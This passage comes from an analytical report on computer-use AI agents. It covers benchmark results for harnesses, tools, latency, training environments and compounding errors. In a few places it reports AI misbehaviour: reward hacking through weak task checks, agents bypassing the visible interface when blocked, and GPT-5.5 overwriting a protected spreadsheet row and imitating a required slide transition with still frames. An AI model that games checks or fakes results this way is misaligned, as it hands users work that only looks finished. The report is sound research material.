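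An interface that turns three steps into 58 could shorten a horizon, because it makes the task harder for the agent without changing how long it takes a human. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake and counts toward the agent's step limit. An agent that typed the formulas row by row could not have finished within the 15-step limit of 2024.

### Code and ready-made recipes on a Mac

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) compared three harnesses on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. There are four variants of each of 169 original tasks, such as creating a calendar and adding three events to it. The simplest harness gives the model only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that runs on the Mac itself, adds a command line, AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling applications) and a library of "skills", which are ready-made recipes for common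 jobs. Agent S3, the framework that led the verified OSWorld list at the end of 2025, splits the work among several agents and has no skill library.

The table gives the single-attempt success rates of four of the models, first on all tasks and then only on those that no recipe covers.

| Model | All tasks, screen only | All tasks, OpenClaw | No recipe, screen only | No recipe, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
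| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 63.3% | 13.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 60.7% | 45.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 46.0% | 19.4% | 22.5% |

With OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 needed about nine steps per task instead of 27, but the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $1.35 because the model had to read about 50% more text.

GPT-5.4 was the best of these models with only a screen and gained almost nothing from OpenClaw. On the 140 tasks that combine several applications, its score fell slightly with OpenClaw, from 48.6% to 45.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 20.7% to 63.6%. GPT-5.4 may already have been using the keyboard for shortcuts. It took 13 steps per task in the screen-only harness, about half as many as Claude.

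Fu and colleagues' conclusion that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its recipes is too broad. Recipes explain why weaker models and GPT-5.4 benefit from OpenClaw at all, but Claude and Gemini gained a great deal without them. The conclusion rests on tasks without a recipe, where five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than with the screen alone. Two of those five, both InternVL models, couldn't write tool calls in the format OpenClaw requires and scored zero on every task. Of the other six models, three did worse with OpenClaw and three did better. Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost three times as many of these tasks with OpenClaw as with the screen alone, and it did about as well in Agent S3 (48.8%) as in OpenClaw.

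The experiment compares whole harnesses, so it doesn't show which feature helped Claude. Besides providing a command line, OpenClaw controls what text the model sees and how the steps follow one another.

### Tool calls on OSWorld

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) ran a cleaner test, keeping the agent and the OSWorld tasks the same and only adding tools that the model could call. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. With one of the added tools, an agent can install an extension in the VS Code editor in one step, compared with at least four using the mouse.

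At each step, the agent could use either the mouse and keyboard or the tools for the application in use. Jia and colleagues judged that tools would make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient. The results below are averages of three runs with up to 50 steps per task.

| Agent | Score, screen only | Score with tools | Steps, screen only | Steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
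| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |

The gains from tools shrink as agents get better at using the screen, much as they did with GPT-5.4 on the Mac. With a limit of 15 steps, tools raised o3's score from 8.3% to 20.4%, still far below Claude Sonnet 4's score without them. Better aim helped o3 much more than tools did. It scored 47.1% without tools when it worked inside Agent S2.5, which uses a second model to find where to click.

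The results may also overstate how much tools would help a typical user. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code that solved 72 OSWorld tasks and turned these solutions into tools. They added 192 tools from existing servers, and reviewers then removed duplicates and anything useful for only one task, which left 158. Tools that began as solutions to the test's own tasks probably fit those tasks better than a typical user's tools would. Even with these tools, the best agents gained little.

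Giving a model more tools can lower its score. For each task, the harness showed the model only the tools for the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown the descriptions of all 158 tools at once, its score at 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Tasks that need several tools in sequence remained hard. On tasks that need four rounds of tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4 solved none with the screen alone and 16.7% with tools.

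The "tool invocation rate" that Jia and colleagues report counts a task only if the agent both chose correctly between tools and the screen and completed the task, so it can never be higher than the agent's score. They interpret the agents' low rates, at most 36.3%, as a sign that models use tools too rarely, but failed tasks also lower the rate. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 36.3% with a score of 43.3%, so it made the right choice in about 84% of the tasks it completed. The correlation that Jia and colleagues report between the rate and the score is also partly built into the definition.

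### Batches and scripts in hour-long tasks

XLANG Lab tested two Claude models on OSWorld 2.0 with one action per step and with batches of several actions. The harness carries out each batch in order, and the model sees the screen again only at the end.

| Agent | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
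| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps, but the agents carried out many more actions in total. Out of 108 tasks, Opus 4.8 completed about two more with batching and Opus 4.7 about five more. Differences this small could easily be chance, especially for Opus 4.7, whose partial score didn't improve.

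Batching is also risky. If an unexpected dialog opens partway through a batch, the remaining actions may go to the wrong window, and the model can detect this only afterwards.

The official harness for OSWorld 2.0 gives agents screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions, with no separate tool for running code, but agents can still open a terminal window and type into it. In the runs XLANG Lab analysed, terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions and clicks made up 27.4%. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, on direct requests to applications and on files. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its budget more evenly, using about 37% for these and about 37% for the visible interface.

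GPT-5.5, which worked through code, completed one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.7. It should have done much better if clumsy interfaces were the main reason for short screen horizons. Working through code did let GPT-5.5 use fewer output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), about 37,000 per task compared with about 150,000 for Opus 4.7. It also scored zero on fewer tasks, 19% against 31%. XLANG Lab notes that it has only one run per model and cannot separate differences in approach from differences in ability, so the comparison is weak evidence.

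Direct edits also caused failures. In a purchase-order task, approvals and rule changes arrive by team chat, and the agent has to add the approved purchases to a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 used the spreadsheet program and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one of the approvals. Another task called for Morph, a slide transition that moves objects smoothly from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 imitated the effect with a series of still frames. In a video-editing task, it matched the look of the finished video but not the timeline of the editing project. A text agent that writes a program rarely has this problem, because the code itself is the product. Office files contain structure that people create without thinking when they use the program's menus, and a script has to preserve that structure explicitly.

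XLANG Lab also found that agents often went around the visible interface when they met an obstacle.

### Delay and outdated screenshots

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading agents step by step as they used a screen. Most of the delay came from model calls to plan the next move, reflect on the last one and judge the result. They also wrote and cross-checked a reference sequence of human actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, with a second version that groups actions to save model calls. All 16 agents they compared took more steps than the reference. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) reports their results as 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the human sequences, with reflection taking 76% to 96% of the time.

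Delay shortens a horizon only if the agent runs out of time or the screen changes while the model is working. The second problem occurs in an OSWorld 2.0 task where the agent has to make a booking on a travel site with a moving pop-up ad. The agent chooses the right coordinates for the close button from the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the harness clicks, so sharper vision wouldn't help.

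The times in *cua-speedrun* suggest how large such a miss could be. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra spent about 76 seconds per OSWorld task on model calls and other processing. It took about six steps per task, so each step took about 13 seconds. In that time, a pop-up drifting at only 10 pixels a second would move 130 pixels, several times the width of a typical close button.

Screens that keep changing are rare in the benchmarks, however. XLANG Lab counts six such tasks among the 108 in OSWorld 2.0. If Claude Opus 4.8 had failed all six and would have passed them with faster reactions, its score would rise from 20.6% to about 26%, and its horizon, by METR's shortcut, from 20 minutes to 29. Real work may involve more live screens, such as video calls or trading software, but changing screens can't explain much of the gap measured on these tasks.

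A screenshot can also be out of date because the harness took it too early. OSWorld's software waits two seconds after every action, which gives menus and dialogs time to open. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns the screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds and expected it to save time, but GPT-6 Astra took 99 seconds per task instead of 90 because it often received the screenshot before the application had reacted. After opening the Save As dialog, for example, it received an image without the dialog and requested another one 5.8 seconds later. Its average number of steps rose from 5.9 to 8.2, while its score hardly changed. The model could have requested a short pause, but current models seem to have learned their habits on slower systems.

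The same tests show how much faster agents have become since *OSWorld-Human*. On a subset of 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and averaged 90 seconds per task, while the students' median on the original 369 tasks was 112 seconds. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but slowness is no longer an obvious handicap on short tasks.

Batching several actions into one response accounts for part of the improvement. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response at its highest reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Allowing several tool calls per response made Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faster at low reasoning effort but slower at high effort.

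Less thinking doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6% at its low reasoning setting, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% at medium. At the low setting it repeated actions that had already failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, and needed 56 model calls per task, compared with about 33 at medium.

### How much of the gap the interface explains

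METR's shortcut can turn these before-and-after scores into a ratio of horizons. If all the tasks in a test are the same length, the ratio depends only on the two scores and the slope, so it can be calculated without human completion times. The following calculations use the slope of 0.6 from software tasks. None of the studies published such ratios.

| Comparison | Score before | Score after | Horizon multiplied by |
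|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen only to OpenClaw | 39.2% | 73.7% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screen only to OpenClaw | 34.2% | 63.3% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4, screen only to OpenClaw | 58.4% | 60.7% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI o3, tools added on OSWorld | 12.8% | 25.2% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, tools added on OSWorld | 40.1% | 43.3% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batches on OSWorld 2.0 | 13.9% | 18.2% | 1.4 |
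| Claude Opus 4.8, batches on OSWorld 2.0 | 18.5% | 20.6% | 1.2 |

The largest gain, 5.5 times, would be a little under half of a 50-fold gap, counted in doublings. That estimate depends on the slope, and would be 2.8 times with a slope of 1 and about 30 times with a slope of 0.3. But models with weak screen-only scores have the most to gain, and a fair estimate of the gap should start from the best screen agent available. GPT-5.4 and Agent S2.5 were the best screen agents in their tests, and each gained only about 10%.

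Multiplying the 2026 horizons by 5.5 would also count some of the gain twice, because Claude Opus 4.8's 20-minute horizon comes from batched runs in which it could already use a terminal. A harness with better support for code might still raise that horizon. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, attempts OSWorld 2.0 tasks with one tool that controls the screen and another that runs commands on the same machine. But a harness's effect is hard to predict. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, both in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and through a plain connection to the model. Compared with the plain connection, Codex raised the model's score on the 50 tasks from 61.8% to 75.6% at low reasoning effort but lowered it from 75.6% to 67.6% at medium effort.

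Gains from code also change what the score measures. Fu and colleagues classify only 124 of their 676 Mac tasks as purely graphical, while 148 need only the command line and 404 involve both. An agent that solves a task with AppleScript hasn't shown that it can read a window or operate a menu, so these scores overstate skill with a screen, as scores on OSWorld's scriptable tasks do.

The screen-only figure still matters for software that agents can only operate through the screen. Jia and colleagues had no tools for the GIMP image editor or the Thunderbird mail program because of the versions OSWorld uses. On the 111 tasks where their tools didn't improve efficiency, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose only from 44.1% to 45.5%. Ordinary iPhone apps give an agent no command line or files to edit, and Claude Opus 5.5's horizon on them was still about two minutes.

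## The supply of training environments

Language models became good at programming partly by practicing on tasks that a computer can grade. Such tasks are scarcer for screen work, because somebody has to build a copy of each application, think up the tasks and write a check for each one. Under the scarcity hypothesis, screen-based agents lag because they have had less of this practice, so more training environments should lengthen their time horizons without any new training method.

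Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this argument most explicitly in *CUA-Gym*. They call the bottleneck "structural rather than algorithmic" and expect the training method that worked for maths and code to work for computer use once there are enough checkable tasks. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, also describe making environments and tasks as a key bottleneck for AI training in general. Experiments so far show that training in built environments raises agents' scores. But the gains in the CUA-Gym experiments correspond to horizons only 1.1 to 1.7 times as long, while the gap with software tasks in mid-2026 was 20- to 50-fold.

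### How an agent learns from practice

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. In the version used for CUA-Gym, the agent makes several attempts at one task from the same starting screen, and a program gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. The training software then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

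A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one attempt, μ the group's average reward, σ its standard deviation, and A the attempt's advantage. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage, and limits how much a single update can change it.

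If all eight attempts at a task succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so tasks have to suit the agent's current ability. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Several wanted an agent to pass at least 2 to 3% of its attempts at a task. One suggested dropping a task once the agent passes about 70% of its attempts.

A training environment needs a known starting state, such as a spreadsheet of sales figures, and a quick way to return to it, because the agent may start again dozens of times. It also needs a task, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region, and an automatic check that accepts every correct result and rejects every shortcut. If the check tested only whether the file contained a pivot table, an empty one would earn the full reward, and training would reinforce making empty tables. Researchers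 call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named resistance to it as a key sign of a good environment.

A model can also learn by imitation. Developers record people, or a stronger model, doing tasks, and train the model to predict the next action from each screen. This doesn't require a check of whether the task succeeded, although developers often use one to discard failed recordings. The model learns from the screens its teacher reached, but its own mistakes will lead it to different ones, a weakness that *PRO-CUA* (2026) describes as a central bottleneck.

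### Why software had a head start

When programmers fix a bug in an open-source project, they commonly add a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. A training environment can use the project before the fix as its starting state, the bug report as its task, and the test as its check. According to Barber and Denain, setting up such a project is cheap enough that many coding environments contain only one task. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite two coding projects, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, in which agents were still improving when the number of tasks reached the tens of thousands.

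*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that real desktop programs rarely give a reliable signal that a task is complete. A finished presentation, for example, has no built-in test. Developers can have a language model judge the result, but such judges sometimes pass failed attempts. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite an experiment, ZeroGUI, in which these false passes made training unstable.

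Live websites are even less suitable for practice. They require logins, limit how fast a visitor can act and can't be reset to an earlier state. An agent that practised booking flights on a real site would buy real tickets. Some sites also block agents. Amazon has blocked most of them and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

Developers therefore build copies, which don't reproduce everything in the originals. The websites in CUA-Gym lack real login procedures, connections to outside services, network delays and rare server failures. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to generate website copies so full of bugs that they are useless for training.

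### What the tasks take to build

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 test agents rather than train them, but they show how much work it can take to build a reliable long task. XLANG Lab's annotators first learned each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying out the software. They then drafted tasks, and a second annotator reviewed each draft. Once the environment was ready, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring, and two people independently did the whole task. If the mean task length is close to the median of 1.6 hours, the human runs alone took about 350 hours in total.

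XLANG Lab also tried cheaper sources of tasks. Questionnaires produced few usable ones, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. A language model proposed many tasks quickly, but with unrealistic files and workflows that combined unrelated operations. The proposals also did not account for other valid solutions, which left openings for reward hacking. XLANG Lab therefore used them only as ideas for human annotators. Loopholes are easy to miss even in careful work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the waypoints, a driving route also passes.

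For CUA-Gym, a team that included some of the same researchers used coding agents for most of this work. One agent prepares the starting state and a correctly finished version. A second agent, which can't see the first one's scripts, writes the check from the task description. The check must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one, and a scan rejects checks that award points just because a file exists. Several language models then vote on each surviving task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it. These last two filters removed about 4,400 of 36,500 tasks, leaving 32,112 across 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation websites. That is an average of 292 per environment, so not every application can have at least 1,000 tasks, as the appendix states.

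The final filter discards tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solved. This removes impossible tasks, but also possible ones that are too hard for that model, which completed fewer than one in ten of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A dataset filtered this way offers little practice on tasks much harder than those Sonnet 4.6 can already solve.

The supply of training environments grew quickly in 2026. For *WebHarbor* (2026), 57 contributors built 153 website environments with 3,518 tasks in about five months. About 65% of the tasks are searches for information, and 36% change data that the site stores. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts 12 existing benchmarks and a set of lightweight copies of OSWorld's desktop under one interface, with more than 30,000 checkable tasks. Openly available screen tasks had become comparable in number to the coding projects that Wang, Lu and colleagues cite,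 but these counts give little indication of how long or varied the tasks are.

### What laboratories pay

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Several people put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. At those prices, 300 tasks for a $20,000 site would cost $60,000 to $600,000, or 3 to 30 times as much as the site.

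The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That figure is for planned spending on all kinds of environments, including those for coding. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that spending was well below the reported plan. In April 2026 The Information reported a $750 million valuation for Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells training environments (Palazzolo, 2026, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*). AI developers were paying such companies for copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel.

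These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. The largest laboratories could afford many more environments, but the people Barber and Denain consulted described quality control as the harder problem, because a company that adds task builders also has to check that they aren't handing the work to a language model.

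### Scores before and after training

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained agents by imitation. Annotators from crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies recorded themselves working on their own computers. The team released 22,625 of these recorded tasks, which cover Windows, macOS and Ubuntu and average 18.6 steps. CUA-Gym used reinforcement learning after a short period of imitation. The table shows scores for the same base models before and after each kind of training. Both models in the CUA-Gym experiments activate only a small part of their parameters for each word.

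| Base model | Training material | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | About 41,000 recorded tasks | OSWorld-Verified | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | More recordings, and 8,000 runs by an AI agent | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 10,858 tasks in more than 80 environments | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | The same | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
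| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | The same | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | The same | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The OpenCUA gains are the largest, but the models it started from could barely operate a computer. An agent that declared every task infeasible would have outscored both base models. The training also included exercises in locating screen elements, along with general text and images, so the recordings don't account for all of the improvement.

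The way OpenCUA used its recordings mattered as much as their number. A model trained directly on about 27,000 of them scored only 4.4% on OSWorld. OpenCUA then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out the reasoning behind each step, including comments on earlier mistakes, and changed other parts of the training method. With the new method, the score rose to 18.5% with about 27,000 recordings and 9.8% with only 7,000.

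In the CUA-Gym experiments, training the 35-billion-parameter model to imitate 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it at about 53%, no better than before, so the gain came from reinforcement learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, and the gain grew with the number of tasks, with no sign of levelling off. After training, the model matched the untrained larger model, which has about 11 times as many parameters. The agents also began to send several actions per step without being told to, which shortened their runs by 33 to 45%.

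By METR's shortcut, with a slope of 0.6, the OSWorld gains multiply the horizon by 1.4 for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one. The WebArena gains multiply it by 1.2 and 1.1, respectively. A 1.7-fold gain is about 0.8 doublings, and closing a 20-fold gap takes 4.3 doublings. More tasks would presumably increase the gains, but the published results don't show by how much. Wang, Lu and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once each because of the cost, so chance may have affected the results.

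### Applications the agent has not practised on

If agents learn to use only the programs they train on, developers will need to build copies of nearly all the software people use. Many of the OSWorld gains in the CUA-Gym experiments came on tasks with software familiar from training. The smaller model improved most on spreadsheets, tasks that combine several programs, and the VS Code editor, and the training tasks include the same spreadsheet program. Neither model had trained on WebArena's sites, where the smaller model gained about half as much as on OSWorld and the larger model about a fifth as much.

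Other studies found some carry-over too. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), training on generated websites raised an agent's score from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld and from 6.4% to 10.3% on MobileWorld, a test on phones. In the OpenCUA experiments, recordings from Windows and macOS improved results on Ubuntu. An agent trained entirely in the simulated interfaces of *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) chose 64% of clicks correctly on real interfaces, though the test used still images rather than whole tasks. Training evidently teaches some general skill with screens, but in the CUA-Gym results, which allow a direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar software, that skill accounts for the smaller part of the improvement.

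WebHarbor should allow a stricter test because it keeps 30 entire websites out of training, along with some tasks from the other 123. A trained agent can then be tested both on new tasks on sites it trained on and on sites it has never seen.

### Does the number of environments matter?

The scarcity hypothesis predicts that a model trained on more environments will do better than the same model trained on fewer. Among these studies, only the CUA-Gym experiments varied the number of environments while holding the model fixed. They used imitation learning because Wang, Lu and colleagues found reinforcement learning too expensive for the comparison.

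Wang, Lu and colleagues trained three copies of the 35-billion-parameter model on successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested them on OSWorld-Verified.

| Environments | Recorded runs | Runs per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Wang, Lu and colleagues report a modest improvement from using 80 environments instead of 10 with the same number of runs. Doubling the runs in the 80 environments to 6,000 produced a substantially larger improvement. They conclude that variety brings gains that more runs alone could not. The experiment can't show this, because it has no fourth copy of the model trained on 6,000 runs from only 10 environments, which might have done as well as the best of the three. The results are better evidence for adding runs than for adding environments.

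*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) keeps the applications and tasks the same but varies how much of each application's features and data the copy includes, and how much of the task the check covers. The results can help developers decide where to save money on a copy, but not whether to build more copies.

Changes in method can also get more out of existing environments, which counts against the hypothesis's claim that new methods aren't needed. In *InfiniteWeb*, giving partial credit let an agent learn from 4.4 times as many tasks, because attempts at a task can differ in how far they got even when all of them fail. *PRO-CUA* uses a second model to score the agent's individual steps, so the agent can learn from failed runs. On three web benchmarks, this did better than imitating successful runs or scoring steps by fixed rules.

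Purchases by large laboratories offer an indirect test of whether a shortage of environments was holding screen agents back. If it was, the hundreds of websites that OpenAI bought, and similar purchases elsewhere, should have helped those agents catch up. Screen horizons grew at least as fast as software horizons between early 2025 and mid-2026. But the laboratories were also buying coding environments and changing much else about their models during that period, so the growth can't be credited to any one purchase.

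None of these experiments measured a time horizon, and most of the tests use tasks that take a person a few minutes. The training tasks are also short. CUA-Gym classes a task of three to ten steps as medium, and even the OpenCUA recordings average fewer than 20 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. Hour-long practice tasks could therefore remain scarce even though short ones have become plentiful. Training on them would also require far more computing per task. XLANG Lab reports that each attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at an OSWorld 2.0 task costs about $72. At that price, which is probably more than a laboratory pays to run its own model, 64 attempts at one task would cost about $4,600.

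## Errors that accumulate over hundreds of steps

A computer-use agent can need hundreds of steps for a task that takes a person an hour or two, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. The accumulation hypothesis is that agents have short time horizons on screen tasks because small errors add up over all those steps. This explains much of the drop in scores between the original OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. But text agents also lose track of long tasks, and the best matched experiments suggest that the screen-specific part of the problem accounts for perhaps a third of the gap between screen and software horizons.

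### How small error rates add up

If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without an error is:

S = pⁿ

The table applies this to several step counts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0.

| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
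| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 20% |
| 99.8% | 94% | 82% | 53% |

An agent that succeeds at 98% of its steps finishes a typical task in the original OSWorld about half the time, but almost never finishes a 318-step task. To finish half of the 318-step tasks, it must average no more than one fatal error in about 460 steps.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the repaired OSWorld, where leading agents take about 30 steps per task. That corresponds to 99.4% success per step. On OSWorld 2.0 it took 191 steps per task with one action per step, so the same reliability would give a score of 32%, but it completed 18.5%. Errors accumulating at a constant rate therefore explain most of the fall, and harder software or stricter scoring could explain the rest. The calculation is rough because 30 steps is an average for the benchmark, not a count for this model.

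The formula fits less well within OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell only from 24% on the shortest group of tasks to 16.7% on those that take a person 90 to 137 minutes. If errors accumulated steadily with human time, the second figure would be about 0.2%, using the typical times assumed earlier for these groups. One reason for the smaller drop is that step counts grow more slowly than human time. XLANG Lab found that agents averaged 301 to 450 steps on 18.9% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour and on 42.9% of those that take over two hours.

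### Noticing and repairing mistakes

An agent can notice and correct its errors, so its steps aren't independent. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps but corrects 90% of those errors. Only 0.2% of its steps then leave an uncorrected error, and it finishes 318-step tasks 53% of the time, compared with 0.2% if it corrected none. Halving the share of errors it fails to correct helps as much as halving the number of errors.

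An early error can also cause later ones. A wrong amount in an expense form makes the total wrong too, and an agent that trusts its earlier work will build on the error. Some failures are also due to chance. In Fu and colleagues' Mac tests, 85.2% of tasks were solved at least once in four tries, but only 58.6% were solved every time.

XLANG Lab divided agents' runs into five-step segments to measure how much effort went into correction. Agents spent 9.8% of the segments checking results. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from problems and repairing mistakes combined. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair.

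XLANG Lab expects large gains from more monitoring and self-repair. The low percentages of time spent on correction don't establish that by themselves, since an agent that made few mistakes would also spend little time repairing them. These agents did leave many mistakes uncorrected, since they failed more than four in five tasks. But more time on repair helps only if the agent has correctly identified what went wrong, and MiniMax M3, which spent the largest share of its time on correction, completed only 4.6% of the tasks.

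### How agents failed on OSWorld 2.0

The table shows how often XLANG Lab's labels for several problems, which can overlap, applied to the 108 runs of each model.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible or partial result that missed a requirement | 85.2% | 84.3% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Stopped too early or without enough checking | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
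| Kept retrying or rechecking without progress | 56.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| Drifted from the goal or lost constraints | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

The label for inexact results does little to explain why agents fail, because nearly every failed task gets it. For each model, the share of tasks with this label and the share of completed tasks add up to between 98% and 100%. The label for stopping too early is more informative, because most of these runs still had steps left. An agent that had checked its work against the instructions could have continued.

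XLANG Lab also read through the runs and found that some agents lost track of requirements in the original instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. Others overlooked information that appeared during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the simulated user. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without requesting the missing financial evidence. In the expense-claim task, an agent read the rules and compared the charges with the bank records, but submitted the form without checking it for wrong fields or missing documents. In her Snorkel AI talk, Yuan added that agents tend not to go back over earlier steps even when something looks wrong.

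### A purchase order with changing rules

The OSWorld 2.0 purchase-order task shows how these failures combine. The user is an accountant preparing the month's purchase orders, and the workbook already contains each team's requests. A manager has posted rules in a team chat channel covering budget limits, permitted purchase types and vendors, required fields, dates and a few exceptions. Private messages clarify particular requests. The agent has to decide which purchases qualify and add them to the form.

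While the agent is reading a colleague's request, a notification announces a new message in the finance channel. A later message reverses an earlier decision about the marketing team's camera, which now qualifies as a special exception. Another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. An agent that had rejected a $1,500 item would have to reconsider it, and one that had approved hardware from the old vendor would have to recheck that entry.

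An agent can read all the initial rules correctly and fill in the form without misclicking, but still get the wrong result because it stopped checking the channel for new messages. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the later corrections, but it missed a delayed approval for a Salesforce purchase, included rejected requests in its log, and changed a row it was supposed to leave alone. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the same approval. XLANG Lab found that once an early decision had become part of an agent's plan, the agent often didn't fully correct it in response to later evidence.

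### Information that is no longer on the screen

XLANG Lab calls information that an agent has to find or keep up to date for itself "hidden state". It reports that agents score lowest on four kinds of task that depend on hidden state: keeping many records consistent, choosing between conflicting sources, revising a plan when new information arrives, and finding facts that the instruction leaves out, such as an employee number in an old claim. In Yuan's example of conflicting sources, an agent has to buy two adjacent concert seats. Two seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but their numbers in the page's code show that they aren't.

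The published scores don't clearly support this ranking.

| Demand on the agent | Tasks | GPT-5.5, partial score | GPT-5.5, completed | Claude Opus 4.7, partial score | Claude Opus 4.7, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unstated information | 43 | 47.3% | 14.0% | 50.4% | 18.6% |
| Tracking many items | 43 | 50.6% | 14.0% | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Resolving conflicting sources | 39 | 51.4% | 20.5% | 48.0% | 15.4% |
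| Reacting to changes mid-task | 10 | 46.2% | 30.0% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 37.5% | 9.1% | 43.2% | 9.1% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 44.0% | 13.3% |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 49.1% | 13.9% |

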